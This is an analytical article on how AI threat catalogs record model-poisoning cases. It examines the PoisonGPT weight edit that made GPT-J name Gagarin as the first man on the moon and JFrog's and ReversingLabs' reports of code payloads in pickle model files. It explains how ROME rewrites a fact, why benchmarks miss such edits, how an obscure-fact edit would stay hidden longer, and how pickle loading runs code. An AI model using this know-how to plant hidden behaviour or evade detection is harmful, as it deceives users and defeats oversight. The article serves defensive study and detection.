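# Poisoned-model cases in AI security threat catalogs and what they prove

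## What threat catalogs record and how to judge a case

A threat catalog is a public reference that lists the methods attackers use to break into or manipulate computer systems, with a name and usually a number for each. Security staff use catalogs to decide what to defend against, plan practice attacks on their own systems, and describe attacks in terms that colleagues at other companies will recognise. Since 2020, several catalogs have covered artificial intelligence, and they treat the poisoned model as a standard threat. A poisoned model is an AI model that somebody has tampered with so that it gives wrong answers or does other things its user never wanted.

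The catalogs and the articles that draw on them cite a small set of cases as evidence that model poisoning happens in practice. These include a chatbot that users taught to insult people, a language model that researchers edited to state a false fact, and model files that carried malware. In some of the cases, nobody altered a model. How much the cases prove depends on what each catalog accepts as a case and on exactly what somebody changed.

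### Four catalogs and their rules of admission

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. The catalog began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) introduced the matrix as a joint release with MITRE and 11 other organisations. Microsoft and MITRE said they had vetted the first entries themselves as effective against machine-learning systems in production. According to a MITRE fact sheet (2023), ATLAS is meant for assessing threats, running practice attacks internally and reporting real attacks.

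Outsiders can propose cases. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes new submission workflows and a switch to monthly releases, so any count of cases applies to only one release. Many submitters are security companies writing up their own research. Trend Micro, for example, announced that its study had become case AML.CS0028 and called the contribution "both rare and highly impactful". Such publicity gives companies an incentive to submit cases, but it is not a reason to doubt the research.

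A case in the catalog does not need to be a real attack or have a public source. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) states in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) that it drew that year's new cases from real-world attacks or realistic red-teaming exercises, in which a group attacks a system with its owner's consent to find weak points. In release 2026.07 of the catalog (MITRE, 2026), four of the first 28 case records have no references. Three of those four are exercises by Microsoft's or MITRE's own red teams.

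MITRE has stricter rules for ATT&CK, its older catalog of attacks on ordinary computer networks, which served as the template for ATLAS. The submission rules in MITRE's *Contribute* exclude hypothetical techniques, laboratory proofs of concept and anything that only red teams have done. Much of ATLAS would not qualify under those rules. The looser standard is sensible because defenders of a young technology want warning before the first real attack, but it means that a technique's inclusion in ATLAS does not by itself show that an attacker has ever used it.

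The public catalog may also omit real attacks. Since September 2024 MITRE has run a separate incident-sharing scheme that accepts reports from anyone. MITRE says a community of trusted contributors then receives the protected, anonymised data. A company that found a backdoored model in its systems could report it there, and the public would never read about it.

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications, by contrast, is organized by risk. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit whose volunteers write ranked lists of software risks, and this list covers applications built on large language models. The 2025 edition has one entry for data and model poisoning and another for the supply chain, which covers models and components obtained from third parties. Each entry lists example attack scenarios, some invented for illustration, and links to further reading. The contributors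 who draft an entry include a case if they judge that it illustrates the risk well, and the case does not have to pass a separate test of evidence.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) comes closest to a register of events. Anyone can submit a report, such as a news article, a court filing or a company's disclosure, and editors decide whether it supports a new incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Its five-part test requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, a harm or credible near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. The causal part is a but-for test, which a case fails if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. For a near harm, something outside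 the AI system must have prevented the harm. An episode counts if a bank clerk stops a transfer to a voice-cloning fraudster, but usually not if a robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

Under the AIID guide, proof-of-concept security demonstrations are presumptively excluded unless they led to harm or credible near harm outside the test, which would rule out most of what researchers have shown about backdoors. The editors record public allegations in careful wording but do not independently adjudicate every claim. The AIID therefore has a stricter harm requirement than ATLAS, but inclusion does not establish that an account is true. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 750 of its incidents and found uncertainty about cause, extent of harm and technical detail unavoidable. Material that describes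 a danger without an event is classed separately as an "issue". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) discussed this class in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, after a backlog of such reports had built up in the review queue.

AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, is modeled on databases that track flaws in ordinary software. It is organized around vulnerabilities, which are ways a system can fail, and uses reports as evidence for them. An AVID entry therefore documents a weakness, whether or not an attacker has exploited it.

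Catalogs can classify the same case differently. The ATLAS record for Tay, a Microsoft chatbot of 2016, links to an AIID incident and to an AVID vulnerability. Another ATLAS record describes how attackers could publish software packages under names that chatbots have invented. MITRE classes it as an exercise, yet its references include AIID Incident 731. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025, and these differing classifications reflect that.

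### What an ATLAS record contains

An ATLAS case record has a name, a description, and short fields for the type of case, the actor, the target, the reporter, the date and the references. Separate entries in the file link each step of the case to the technique the attacker used. Five records show how these fields are filled in.

| Case in ATLAS | Type | Actor | Target | Reporter | Date | References |
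|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal Poisoning | Incident | Unknown | VirusTotal | McAfee Advanced Threat Research | 2020 | 0 |
| ClearviewAI Misconfiguration | Incident | Researchers at spiderSilk | Clearview AI facial recognition tool | none | April 2020 | 3 |
| Tay Poisoning | Incident | 4chan users | Microsoft's Tay chatbot | Microsoft | 23 March 2016 | 4 |
| PoisonGPT | Exercise | Mithril Security researchers | Hugging Face users | none | July 2023 | 1 |
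| Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning Models in Mobile Apps | Exercise | Five named researchers | Android apps with machine learning | none | 18 January 2021 | 1 |

The type field matters most. An Incident is meant to be something that happened in the world, and an Exercise is a demonstration by researchers or a red team. A MITRE (2024) slide describes Exercise as "Red Teaming/Real World Demonstration", and the words "Real World" have probably caused some confusion. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, says ATLAS contains 57 "real-world case studies", but that description fits the Exercises only if a researcher's demonstration counts as a real-world case.

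The types "Incident" and "Exercise" also don't reliably show whether an attacker was malicious or whether an attack took place in a laboratory. MITRE types the Clearview AI case as an Incident, although the person who got into the company's misconfigured private code repository was an outside researcher. The repository contained production credentials and the keys to cloud storage that held some 70,000 video samples. MITRE's description explains what a bad actor could do with access to training data, but reports no change to any model. In another case, a lone researcher attacked MathGPT, a public website, obtained its secret access key and carried out a denial-of-service attack. The description calls this an incident, but the type field lists it as an Exercise.

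Among the first 28 records, only Incidents name a reporter, and the reporter is often the target, as with Microsoft for Tay and PyTorch for an attack on PyTorch. A target knows a lot about what happened but also has a reputation to protect. No field records whether anyone suffered harm, whether a third party checked the account, or which part of a model changed. Readers have to get this information from the description, the linked techniques and any references.

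MITRE added a further label in September 2025, this time for techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines technique maturity as the level of evidence behind a technique's use, on three levels:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

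Under this definition, a single incident is enough to make a technique "Realized", even if the attack harmed nobody. The label applies to the technique as MITRE defines it, which can be broad. In the 2026 file, "Acquire Public AI Artifacts" is Realized, while the narrower "Datasets" beneath it is only Demonstrated. If a broad technique covers several ways of tampering with a model, a real attack using any one of them makes the whole technique Realized, and readers can't tell from the label alone which one was used.

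### Where something malicious can sit

A machine-learning model is a calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Take a toy spam filter that counts four strings of letters in an email and computes

score = 3 × "free" + 2 × "winner" − 4 × "invoice" + 0 × "zqv"

and marks the email as spam if the score is above 2. The numbers 3, 2, −4 and 0 are the weights. Nobody types them in. In training, a program goes through thousands of emails that people have already sorted, and nudges the weights until the scores agree with the sorting. A large language model rests on the same principle, with billions of weights and a far longer calculation, and a person who looks at the weights one by one learns next to nothing about what the model will do.

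The recipe for the calculation (multiply, add, compare with 2) is the computation graph. To share a model, its maker saves the weights in a file, along with either the graph or a description that lets other software rebuild it. Common formats include ONNX, HDF5, PyTorch, TensorFlow and pickle, a Python format that can run code while a program reads it. To load a model, a program opens the file, sets up the graph and copies the weights into memory. The model can then take inputs. Many people load other people's models from hubs such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload and download them.

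The most direct way for an attacker to get certain spam through the toy filter is to change the weight of "zqv" from 0 to −50. Ordinary emails never contain that string, so the filter treats them as before, while the attacker's emails include it and always pass. This is a weight-level backdoor, and "zqv" is its trigger. In symbols, if the original model computes f(x; w) from an input x and weights w, the attacker looks for altered weights w′ such that f(x; w′) ≈ f(x; w) for ordinary inputs, while f(x + t; w′) is whatever the attacker wants once the trigger t is present. Anyone could spot the −50 among four weights, but in a model with billions, comparing the weights with a trusted original shows that something changed without showing what the change does.

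The attacker could instead leave the weights unchanged and add a step to the graph that answers "not spam" whenever "zqv" occurs. The two filters behave alike from the outside, but they differ in what a defender can do. Anyone who inspects the graph can find the added step, and further training of the weights will not remove it.

An attacker can also tamper with a chat model's chat template, a small program that combines the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation and the user's latest message into the single text the model receives. The template comes with the model and runs at every exchange. A malicious template can add a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contains a particular phrase. The model's weights are unchanged, and the model follows the added instruction as it should follow any other.

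A code payload is ordinary program code inside the model file that runs when somebody loads the file. It can steal passwords or give the attacker control of the machine before the filter scores any email. The code is separate from the calculation that scores emails, so the filter may still work very well.

Finally, the attacker can plant training data. If enough emails that contain "zqv" enter the training set marked as legitimate, training will lower the weight without the attacker ever touching the model. This route changes the weights only if the developer collects the planted data, fails to filter it out and trains on it, and the effect survives everything else the model learns. Planted data is therefore evidence of an attempt, and somebody has to test the model to establish whether it was poisoned.

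Many attacks on AI systems touch none of these places. In *MITRE ATLAS*, a talk at an event of the US standards institute NIST, Liaghati (2025) gave examples of recent malicious attacks, including some that hit the computing workloads behind AI systems and were "not part of the actual model".

### Two meanings of "backdoor"

In network security, a backdoor is a way into a machine, such as a program that an attacker leaves behind after breaking in so that he can return and give commands. In machine learning, the word means a hidden behaviour of a model that a trigger switches on. The spam filter with the altered weight has a backdoor in this second sense, even though the attacker cannot read any files on the computer where it runs.

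ATLAS covers both kinds of backdoor. Its mobile-app case uses the word in the machine-learning sense. In another case, a researcher set up false company accounts on Hugging Face and showed that malware in a model file could give him access to the company's systems, which is a backdoor in the network sense. A headline about a "backdoored model" could describe either, but they call for different defences. A scan for executable code may catch the malware, but it won't detect altered weights.

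### Five questions for each case

Since neither the type of a case nor the word "backdoor" settles what happened, each case needs the same five questions.

1. What did somebody alter? The answer can be the weights, the computation graph, the chat template, code in the file, the training data, or nothing that anyone observed. Several cases rest on access that would have allowed an alteration, and they belong under the last answer.

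2. Is there a trigger? A model that is wrong for everyone, all the time, is damaged or biased, but it has no backdoor. The border can be thin when an edit affects a single narrow topic, because a question on that topic then works rather like a trigger.

3. Who acted, and what shows intent? Researchers who publish their method have stated their intent. With unknown uploaders one has to infer it from what the code or the data does, and a harmless test by a curious user can look much like the first step of an attack.

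4. Did it reach users or cause harm? Upload, download, loading and damage are separate steps, and evidence for an early one does not carry over to the next. A download counter also includes automated scanners and the researchers themselves.

5. Who verified it, and does the artefact survive? The best case is a file that other people can still obtain and test. Hubs have good reason to delete malicious files, and what remains afterwards is often one company's account of a file that nobody else can examine.

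## PoisonGPT: a language model edited to state a false fact

In July 2023 Mithril Security, which was developing a tool to prove where AI models come from, edited an open language model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The company uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under a publisher name one letter short of the real publisher's. ATLAS lists the episode as case AML.CS0019. Mithril changed the model's weights and published its code, so outsiders can check most of its claims.

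### What Mithril Security did

Huynh and Hardouin's *PoisonGPT* is the company's own account. They began with GPT-J-6B, a model with about six billion weights that the research group EleutherAI had released for anyone to use. They gave a public editing program the unfinished sentence "The first man who landed on the moon was" and a new ending, "Yuri Gagarin", and the program returned a model with altered weights. When they asked the edited model who first set foot on the moon, it gave the false answer, but it answered another question correctly.

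Huynh and Hardouin then uploaded the model to a new Hugging Face repository under the name EleuterAI, without the "h". In their post, they imagine a school that uses the poisoned model as a history tutor and passes the false fact on to its students. They concede that the false name is easy to defend against, since only EleutherAI's administrators can upload under the real one and the trick works only on users who get the name wrong. They treat the impersonation as optional, because an attacker could also publish an edited model under their own name and wait for people to adopt it.

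They tested whether a hub could screen out such a model with a standard benchmark by running the original and edited versions on ToxiGen, which measures how well a model recognises toxic statements about minority groups. The two accuracies differed by 0.1%, so a hub that set a pass mark on ToxiGen would have accepted both models.

Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril announced what it had done. Huynh and Hardouin give their public admission as the reason, while a Hugging Face spokeswoman cited the company's policy against intentionally deceptive content. Neither side mentions a scan or user complaint exposing the edit before the announcement.

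A copy remained available for testing under the company's own name as Mithril Security's *gpt-j-6B* (2023), whose commit history dates the upload to 2 July. More than a year later, an automatic converter on Hugging Face produced a second version in safetensors, a file format that stores only numbers and cannot run code when loaded. The format protects well against code payloads but not against a false fact, because the false fact is in the numbers, which the converter copies unchanged.

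### How ROME finds and rewrites a fact

The editing program used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Meng, Bau and colleagues developed this method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to study where language models store facts, and warned that people could abuse it to insert misinformation.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (GPT-J has 28). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately.

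To find out which part of a language model retrieves a fact, Meng and colleagues ran the same sentence through the model three times. For example, "The Space Needle is in downtown" should continue with "Seattle". In the first run, they recorded every vector. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the model mostly lost the answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one recorded vector, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" became likely again, that vector must have carried information about the city.

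They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. On average, the model gave the correct word a probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% with the noise. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points. Restoring the outputs of the feed-forward parts at that token, over a run of neighbouring layers, raised it by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve what the model has stored about a subject when it processes the last token of the subject's name. They found a similar pattern in GPT-J.

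The feed-forward part contains two tables of weights, or matrices. The first turns a token's vector into another vector, which Meng and colleagues treat as a key, k. The second matrix, W, multiplies the key to produce a value, v = Wk, which the model adds to its running representation of the token. On this view, W is a memory that returns a subject's properties when given the subject's key. To change a fact, an editor has to change W so that the same key retrieves a new value.

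The editor gets k by running the subject's name through the model after various short, random openings and averaging the resulting keys. It finds v by search, trying values at that point in the calculation until one makes the model complete the sentence with the new ending. A penalty discourages values that change what the model predicts after "[subject] is a", so that, for example, the model still describes the first man on the moon as a man. The weights do not change during this search.

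The last step writes the pair into W. Let K be a matrix whose columns are the keys already in use, and V the matrix of their values. Meng and colleagues assume that the trained W fits these pairs as closely as possible, in the sense that it minimises the squared error of WK − V. That gives

W KKᵀ = V Kᵀ

The new matrix W′ should minimise the same error, but with the added condition that W′k = v. The standard method for a minimum with a condition attached (a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector L) gives

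W′ KKᵀ = V Kᵀ + L kᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for KKᵀ leaves (W′ − W)C = L kᵀ, and therefore

W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Putting this into W′k = v fixes L:

L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The numerator is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the old matrix returned. C records which directions ordinary keys point in, and including it in the formula shifts the change away from directions that many other keys share. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys that they collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model. The added term is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, so all its rows are multiples of one row. Such a matrix has rank one, which gives the method its name. An edit to GPT-2 XL took about two seconds on one graphics card.

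### The update in two dimensions

A small example shows what the formula does. Let W and C both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so the old memory returns every key unchanged. Suppose the editor wants the key k = (0.6, 0.8) to retrieve v = (1, 0).

- The old matrix returns Wk = (0.6, 0.8), so the gap is v − Wk = (0.4, −0.8).
- The bottom of the fraction is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so L = (0.4, −0.8).
- The added matrix Lkᵀ has the rows (0.24, 0.32) and (−0.48, −0.64).
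- The new matrix W′ has the rows (1.24, 0.32) and (−0.48, 0.36).

Multiplying W′ by k gives 1.24 × 0.6 + 0.32 × 0.8 = 1 and −0.48 × 0.6 + 0.36 × 0.8 = 0, the value the editor asked for. The vector (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to k, still maps to (−0.8, 0.6).

Most vectors lie between these extremes. The vector (0.8, 0.6) points in nearly the same direction as k, and the new matrix sends it to (1.184, −0.168), far from where the old matrix sent it. The edit moves any input x by L multiplied by (C⁻¹k)ᵀx, where (C⁻¹k)ᵀx measures how much x overlaps with the edited key. The effect shrinks with the overlap and disappears only when the overlap is zero. In a model the size of GPT-J, keys have thousands of dimensions, so the keys for two unrelated subjects usually overlap far less than two vectors in two dimensions.

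### Side effects of an edit

Huynh and Hardouin wrote that the edited model operates accurately for every prompt except the target. Measurements of ROME support a slightly weaker claim. Meng and colleagues tested it on GPT-J with 2,000 records from CounterFact, their dataset of false statements. The model rated the false answer above the true one in 16.3% of cases before editing and 99.9% after, or 99.1% when the question was worded differently. They also asked about neighbouring subjects, for which the original answer was still true. GPT-J preferred the true answer for 83.0% of these before the edit and 78.9% after it. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts caused a much larger drop, to 10.3%.

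An edit can also affect text beyond the fact it targets. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that the island's surroundings include Edinburgh's historic castle and a golf course. But an edit may leave closely related statements unchanged. ROME treats "the Space Needle is in Seattle" and "the landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" as separate facts, so changing both takes two edits. A pupil who asked Mithril's model what Gagarin was famous for might well have received a correct answer.

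Readers may also notice some loss of quality. Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent, a difference that the automatic scores did not show.

In rare cases, a single edit wrecks the whole model. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, applied ROME to the CounterFact statements one at a time, starting from a fresh model each time. Of the roughly 22,000 statements, 85 made GPT-J collapse. In the worst case, its accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two choices per question, fell from 75.4% to 51.9%, close to guessing. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, it fell from 61.4% to zero.

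The edits that made GPT-J collapse mostly involved a subject that was a single common word at the very start of the sentence, such as "Canada" or "Flickr". Mithril's subject was a seven-word phrase that followed "The", so its edit was unlikely to cause collapse. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) traces the problem to an inconsistency in ROME's official code, which mixes two kinds of key, and to the unusual way the affected models represent the first token of a text. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) offers a corrected version that avoids sudden collapse over a series of edits, although performance still declines as the number of edits grows.

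### Why the benchmark missed the edit

Any broad benchmark would expose a collapsed model, but it could easily miss a clean edit. Suppose one in a million of the questions people might ask touches the edited fact. A benchmark of 10,000 questions drawn at random then has about a 1% chance of including any of them. If it includes one, the score falls by only 0.01 percentage points, and the wrong answer is hard to notice among the many that a model like GPT-J gives anyway.

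ToxiGen was a particularly weak test of this edit because its items concern toxic language, not space flight. The 0.1% gap confirms that the edit did no general damage that ToxiGen can measure. MITRE ATLAS cites the same figure as evidence that the model's behaviour "can be difficult to detect". That is true if a defender relies on tests like ToxiGen, but a history quiz with a question about the moon landing would have revealed the edit.

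Later experiments with many more edits confirm that general benchmark scores are a poor way to detect false-fact edits. Yang and colleagues used ROME to apply 107 such edits in a row to Llama 2 7B, choosing statements that had not caused collapse on their own. Accuracy went from 78.5% to 78.0% on PIQA and from 36.9% to 36.8% on a sample of MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama 3 8B after misinformation edits with ROME. Scores went from 62.2 to 61.1 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 33.0 to 31.9 on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine.

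Tests for the side effects of an edit can also mislead. A common one measures "locality", the share of unrelated questions on which the edited model's answers stay the same. Yang and colleagues describe one edit to GPT-2 XL that had a perfect locality score of 1 but left the model close to guessing on PIQA, and another that scored 0 but barely changed its PIQA accuracy.

### How a defender could find the edit

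The easiest check is to compare the suspect file with the original. EleutherAI's weights were public, so a checksum (a short fingerprint computed from a file) would have shown that the copy on the EleuterAI page was not the original GPT-J. Subtracting the original weights from the suspect ones also shows how they were changed. In the toy case, the difference W′ − W has the rows (0.24, 0.32) and (−0.48, −0.64), and the second row is −2 times the first. Ordinary training is unlikely to leave such a regular pattern in a single matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains how this rank-one pattern can help identify the edited layer, and how the altered matrix can help identify the kind of relation the editor changed.

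Comparing a model with the original works against impersonation, the attack Mithril staged. It works less well against someone who openly publishes an "improved" GPT-J, because its weights are expected to differ from EleutherAI's. Further training after the edit would probably also obscure the pattern it leaves.

Other methods examine how a model behaves when it answers a particular question. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) was the first work to propose detecting edits as a task, partly motivated by malicious editing, and it supplied three baseline detectors. The 2026 benchmarking study trained a light classifier on models' outputs and internal representations and detected edits made with ROME. *Position* (2025), a paper on the safety risks of editing, notes that this kind of classifier needs examples of edited and unedited facts to learn from and does poorly on some edits made by MALMEN,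 a method in which a helper network computes the changes to the weights. Identifying the type of edit is also error-prone. The best baseline in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* (2024) was wrong 13.82% of the time.

These classifiers also need a list of questions to check, so they can flag the false answer about the moon only if a defender asks about it. A hub could test every upload on a long list of famous facts, which would have included the one Mithril changed. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection for longer would change an obscure fact, such as the safe dose of a rarely used drug.

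### Whether a false fact is a backdoor

Huynh told a reporter that the edit was a "backdoor", and Mithril Security's Hugging Face page lists another model, falcon-7b-backdoor, dated the day before the GPT-J upload. The edit partly fits the usual definition of a backdoor, which IBM's *What is data poisoning?* also uses. Mithril altered the weights on purpose, the model behaved normally on nearly everything, and one narrow class of inputs produced an answer that Mithril had chosen. The edit is a backdoor if a question about the first moon landing counts as a trigger.

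In PoisonGPT, the trigger is the question itself. The spam filter with the altered weight correctly blocks a spam email unless the attacker adds "zqv" to it. With PoisonGPT, anyone who asks about the first man on the moon can get the false answer, including testers, and the attacker can't exempt the testers or aim the answer at one victim. This makes the edit easier to discover than a backdoor with a secret trigger, since an honest user can run into it by asking an ordinary question.

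Triggers need not be secret, as a defender of the wider definition could point out. An attacker might train a model to praise any product whose description contains a certain company's name, which innocent users would type every day. Most people would call this a backdoor. The trigger can still be separated from the task, because if a user replaces the company's name with another, the model reviews the same product without the trained bias. The phrase "the first man who landed on the moon" can't be separated from Mithril's question in this way, because removing it leaves no question to answer.

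A worse problem with the wider definition is that, if a question can be its own trigger, any model that learned a factual mistake in training behaves like a backdoored one, since it is normal except on that topic. The two would differ only in the intention of whoever caused the mistake, which can't be determined from the weights. Requiring a trigger that is separable from the question avoids this problem and reserves "backdoor" for attacks in which a model can pass a test on the same task it will later fail.

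By that stricter definition, PoisonGPT has poisoned weights but no backdoor. The same is true of the Llama-2-7b model that a researcher edited to state false facts in another ATLAS exercise. *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*, a page in PromptRiskDB's third-party copy of the catalog, describes that exercise. MITRE's classification fits this reading, since it maps the Mithril edit to a technique named "Poison AI Model", whose maturity PromptRiskDB labels "Demonstrated". A count of backdoors that uses the wider definition can include both cases, but it should state that neither has a secret trigger.

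Attackers can still use model editing to plant real backdoors. *BadEdit: Backdooring large language models by model editing* (2024) uses it for this purpose. Mithril stored the new value under the key of an ordinary subject. To create a backdoor, an attacker in principle needs only to store it under a key that a rare string produces.

### What the exercise established

ATLAS divides the case into seven steps. Mithril carried out four of them. It downloaded GPT-J, edited it, compared it with the original and uploaded the result. The other three describe what might have followed. Unwitting users "could have" built the model into applications, people might have lost trust in those applications, and they might have lost trust in EleutherAI or in AI generally. MITRE words the steps carefully but lists all seven in one sequence, so a reader who skims them could think they all happened. Some later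 descriptions present PoisonGPT as a real-world attack.

The technical claim is well supported. One demonstration with one question would be weak evidence on its own, but Meng and colleagues had already shown that ROME works on GPT-J in nearly every case they tried, and Mithril released the code for its edit. The exercise also showed that in July 2023 Hugging Face accepted an altered copy of a well-known model from a publisher whose name was deceptively similar to the original publisher's. Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but did not tell it about the upload, so Hugging Face had no special reason to accept it.

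There is no evidence that anyone relied on the model. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), users downloaded it more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. Some of those downloads may have come from readers of Mithril's post, which included a command for rerunning the ToxiGen test that fetched the model from the EleuterAI page. The page warned visitors that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it did not mention the false fact. Huynh told Vice he was "pretty sure" that the people who downloaded the model knew what it was, and he thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in a product. By then he had an interest in playing down the harm, but no victims have been reported.

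The school with the history tutor was imaginary. Huynh described GPT-J as a base model that was "not very powerful". A base model only continues text, so a developer would normally train it further before pupils could use it as a tutor. Huynh and Hardouin report no test of whether the false fact survives that training.

Mithril also had a commercial interest in the demonstration. Its post ends by inviting readers to join the waiting list for AICert, the company's tool for tying a model to its training data and code, and it warns of poisoned models "shaking entire democracies". Hugging Face's spokeswoman agreed that provenance matters but said the framing served as an advertisement. The commercial motive is a good reason to discount the forecast about democracies, but not the edit itself, which anyone with the code can repeat.

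Barracuda's *PoisonGPT* (2025), published more than two years after the exercise, reports that nobody had yet confirmed a case of hostile actors publishing a poisoned model. This statement carries some weight because Barracuda sells security products and would gain from naming such a case. But it is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because Hugging Face acted on PoisonGPT after its creators announced it, and an attacker who had changed an obscure fact would have kept quiet.

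## Malicious code in uploaded model files

An attacker can target the person loading a model by putting an ordinary program in the model file. This doesn't require changing the model's weights, as Mithril Security did in PoisonGPT to make GPT-J name the wrong person as the first on the moon. The security companies JFrog and ReversingLabs made such files widely known in February 2024 and February 2025, respectively. ATLAS lists the ReversingLabs find as case AML.CS0031 and classifies it as an Incident, a label it does not give PoisonGPT.

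Both companies called these files malicious models, which is fair because the files attacked the computers that loaded them. It is much less clear that hostile people uploaded them. Neither company reported a model that gave wrong answers.

### How reading a pickle file can run code

A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding a Python object, such as a set of model weights, and the program that loads the file carries them out in order. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes this process. The program keeps its intermediate results on a stack, with the newest item on top. Many instructions only add a number or some text to the stack. Others are used to run functions, which Python sometimes has to do to rebuild a complicated object. One type of instruction fetches a function by name, and an instruction called REDUCE runs that function on whatever input the file supplies.

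The pickle format lets a file call functions that have nothing to do with models. Hugging Face gives the harmless example of a pickle that stores the sentence "my friend needs to know this" and contains a few extra instructions that make Python print a taunt. Loading the file prints the taunt and then returns the stored sentence unchanged.

The same trick works on the toy spam filter, whose four weights are 3, 2, −4 and 0. Suppose that somebody adds instructions to print the word "hello" at the start of its file. In slightly simplified form, loading then goes like this:

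| Instruction in the file | What the loading program does | Pile afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the function "print" | Finds Python's printing function | print |
| Add the text "hello" | Puts the text on top | print, "hello" |
| Run the function | Shows "hello" on the screen | an empty result |
| Add 3, 2, −4 and 0 | Puts the numbers on top | an empty result, 3, 2, −4, 0 |
| Gather the four numbers | Turns them into a list | an empty result, [3, 2, −4, 0] |
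| Stop | Hands the top item to the user | the user has [3, 2, −4, 0] |

The user gets the same four weights as before. An email that contains "free" twice and "invoice" once scores 3 × 2 − 4 = 2 with either file, which is not above the threshold, so the filter lets it through. Testing the filter on emails would never reveal the added code. An attacker would replace the printing function with one that runs commands on the computer, and those commands would finish or continue in the background while the user worked with a filter that behaved normally.

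A malicious model file doesn't need to contain a model. 8kSec, a security training company, built a 109-byte file with a standard model file name that runs a harmless command when loaded. The company writes that, with a real payload, such a file would be an attack that "never touches the model's actual behaviour".

However, a code payload can change a model. It runs before the user receives the weights, so it could in principle overwrite the toy filter's last weight with −50 in the computer's memory, while the file on the hub would still contain a 0. Someone therefore has to read the code to find out what it does to the weights. JFrog and ReversingLabs did so, and they describe code that connects the victim's computer to a stranger's.

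Python's official documentation warns that pickle "is not secure" and that people should load only data they trust, but many developers still use it. *PickleBall* (2025), which tracked the formats of popular models on Hugging Face, found that 21% of them were available only as pickles. Those models were downloaded more than 400 million times a month and included over 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

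PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, has a restricted loader that is supposed to load weights and reject other instructions. But *SafePickle* (2026) cites a finding that this loader rejects 15% of the files on Hugging Face, which gives users a reason to turn it off. The paper also warns that a malicious file might get around such a loader. Attackers can also use other formats. JFrog points out that models made with Keras, another popular toolkit, can run code through a component called a Lambda layer.

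### JFrog's hundred models

JFrog scans new uploads to Hugging Face several times a day. Its report *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* counts around 100 models with "real, harmful payloads", which the company says excludes false positives. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a summary on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that 95% of the models used PyTorch. Around 20% of the models opened a remote shell, which lets someone elsewhere run commands on the victim's computer.

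Later in its post, JFrog writes that most of the "malicious" payloads (JFrog's quotation marks) were attempts by researchers or bug hunters to get code to run "for seemingly legitimate purposes". Bug hunters look for software flaws in return for rewards, and JFrog mentions Huntr, a reward scheme for AI software. JFrog's examples include a researcher's payload that opens the calculator on a Mac.

Describing most of the payloads as both harmful and legitimate seems contradictory. JFrog probably used "harmful" for any code that runs when somebody loads the model, as opposed to code that only looks suspicious to a scanner. The statement about researchers would then concern why people uploaded the files. Alternatively, the two statements may cover different sets of models, since JFrog does not say whether "most" refers to the same 100.

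The post does not break down its count by intent, so readers cannot tell how many of the files were attacks. The figure of 100 may well be right for files that nobody should load, but it is almost certainly too high for attacks. Security companies also upload such files. JFrog's researchers uploaded a model called m3e_biased that simulated an attack, got past Hugging Face's scanner and had no warning on its page. JFrog does not say whether its count includes this model.

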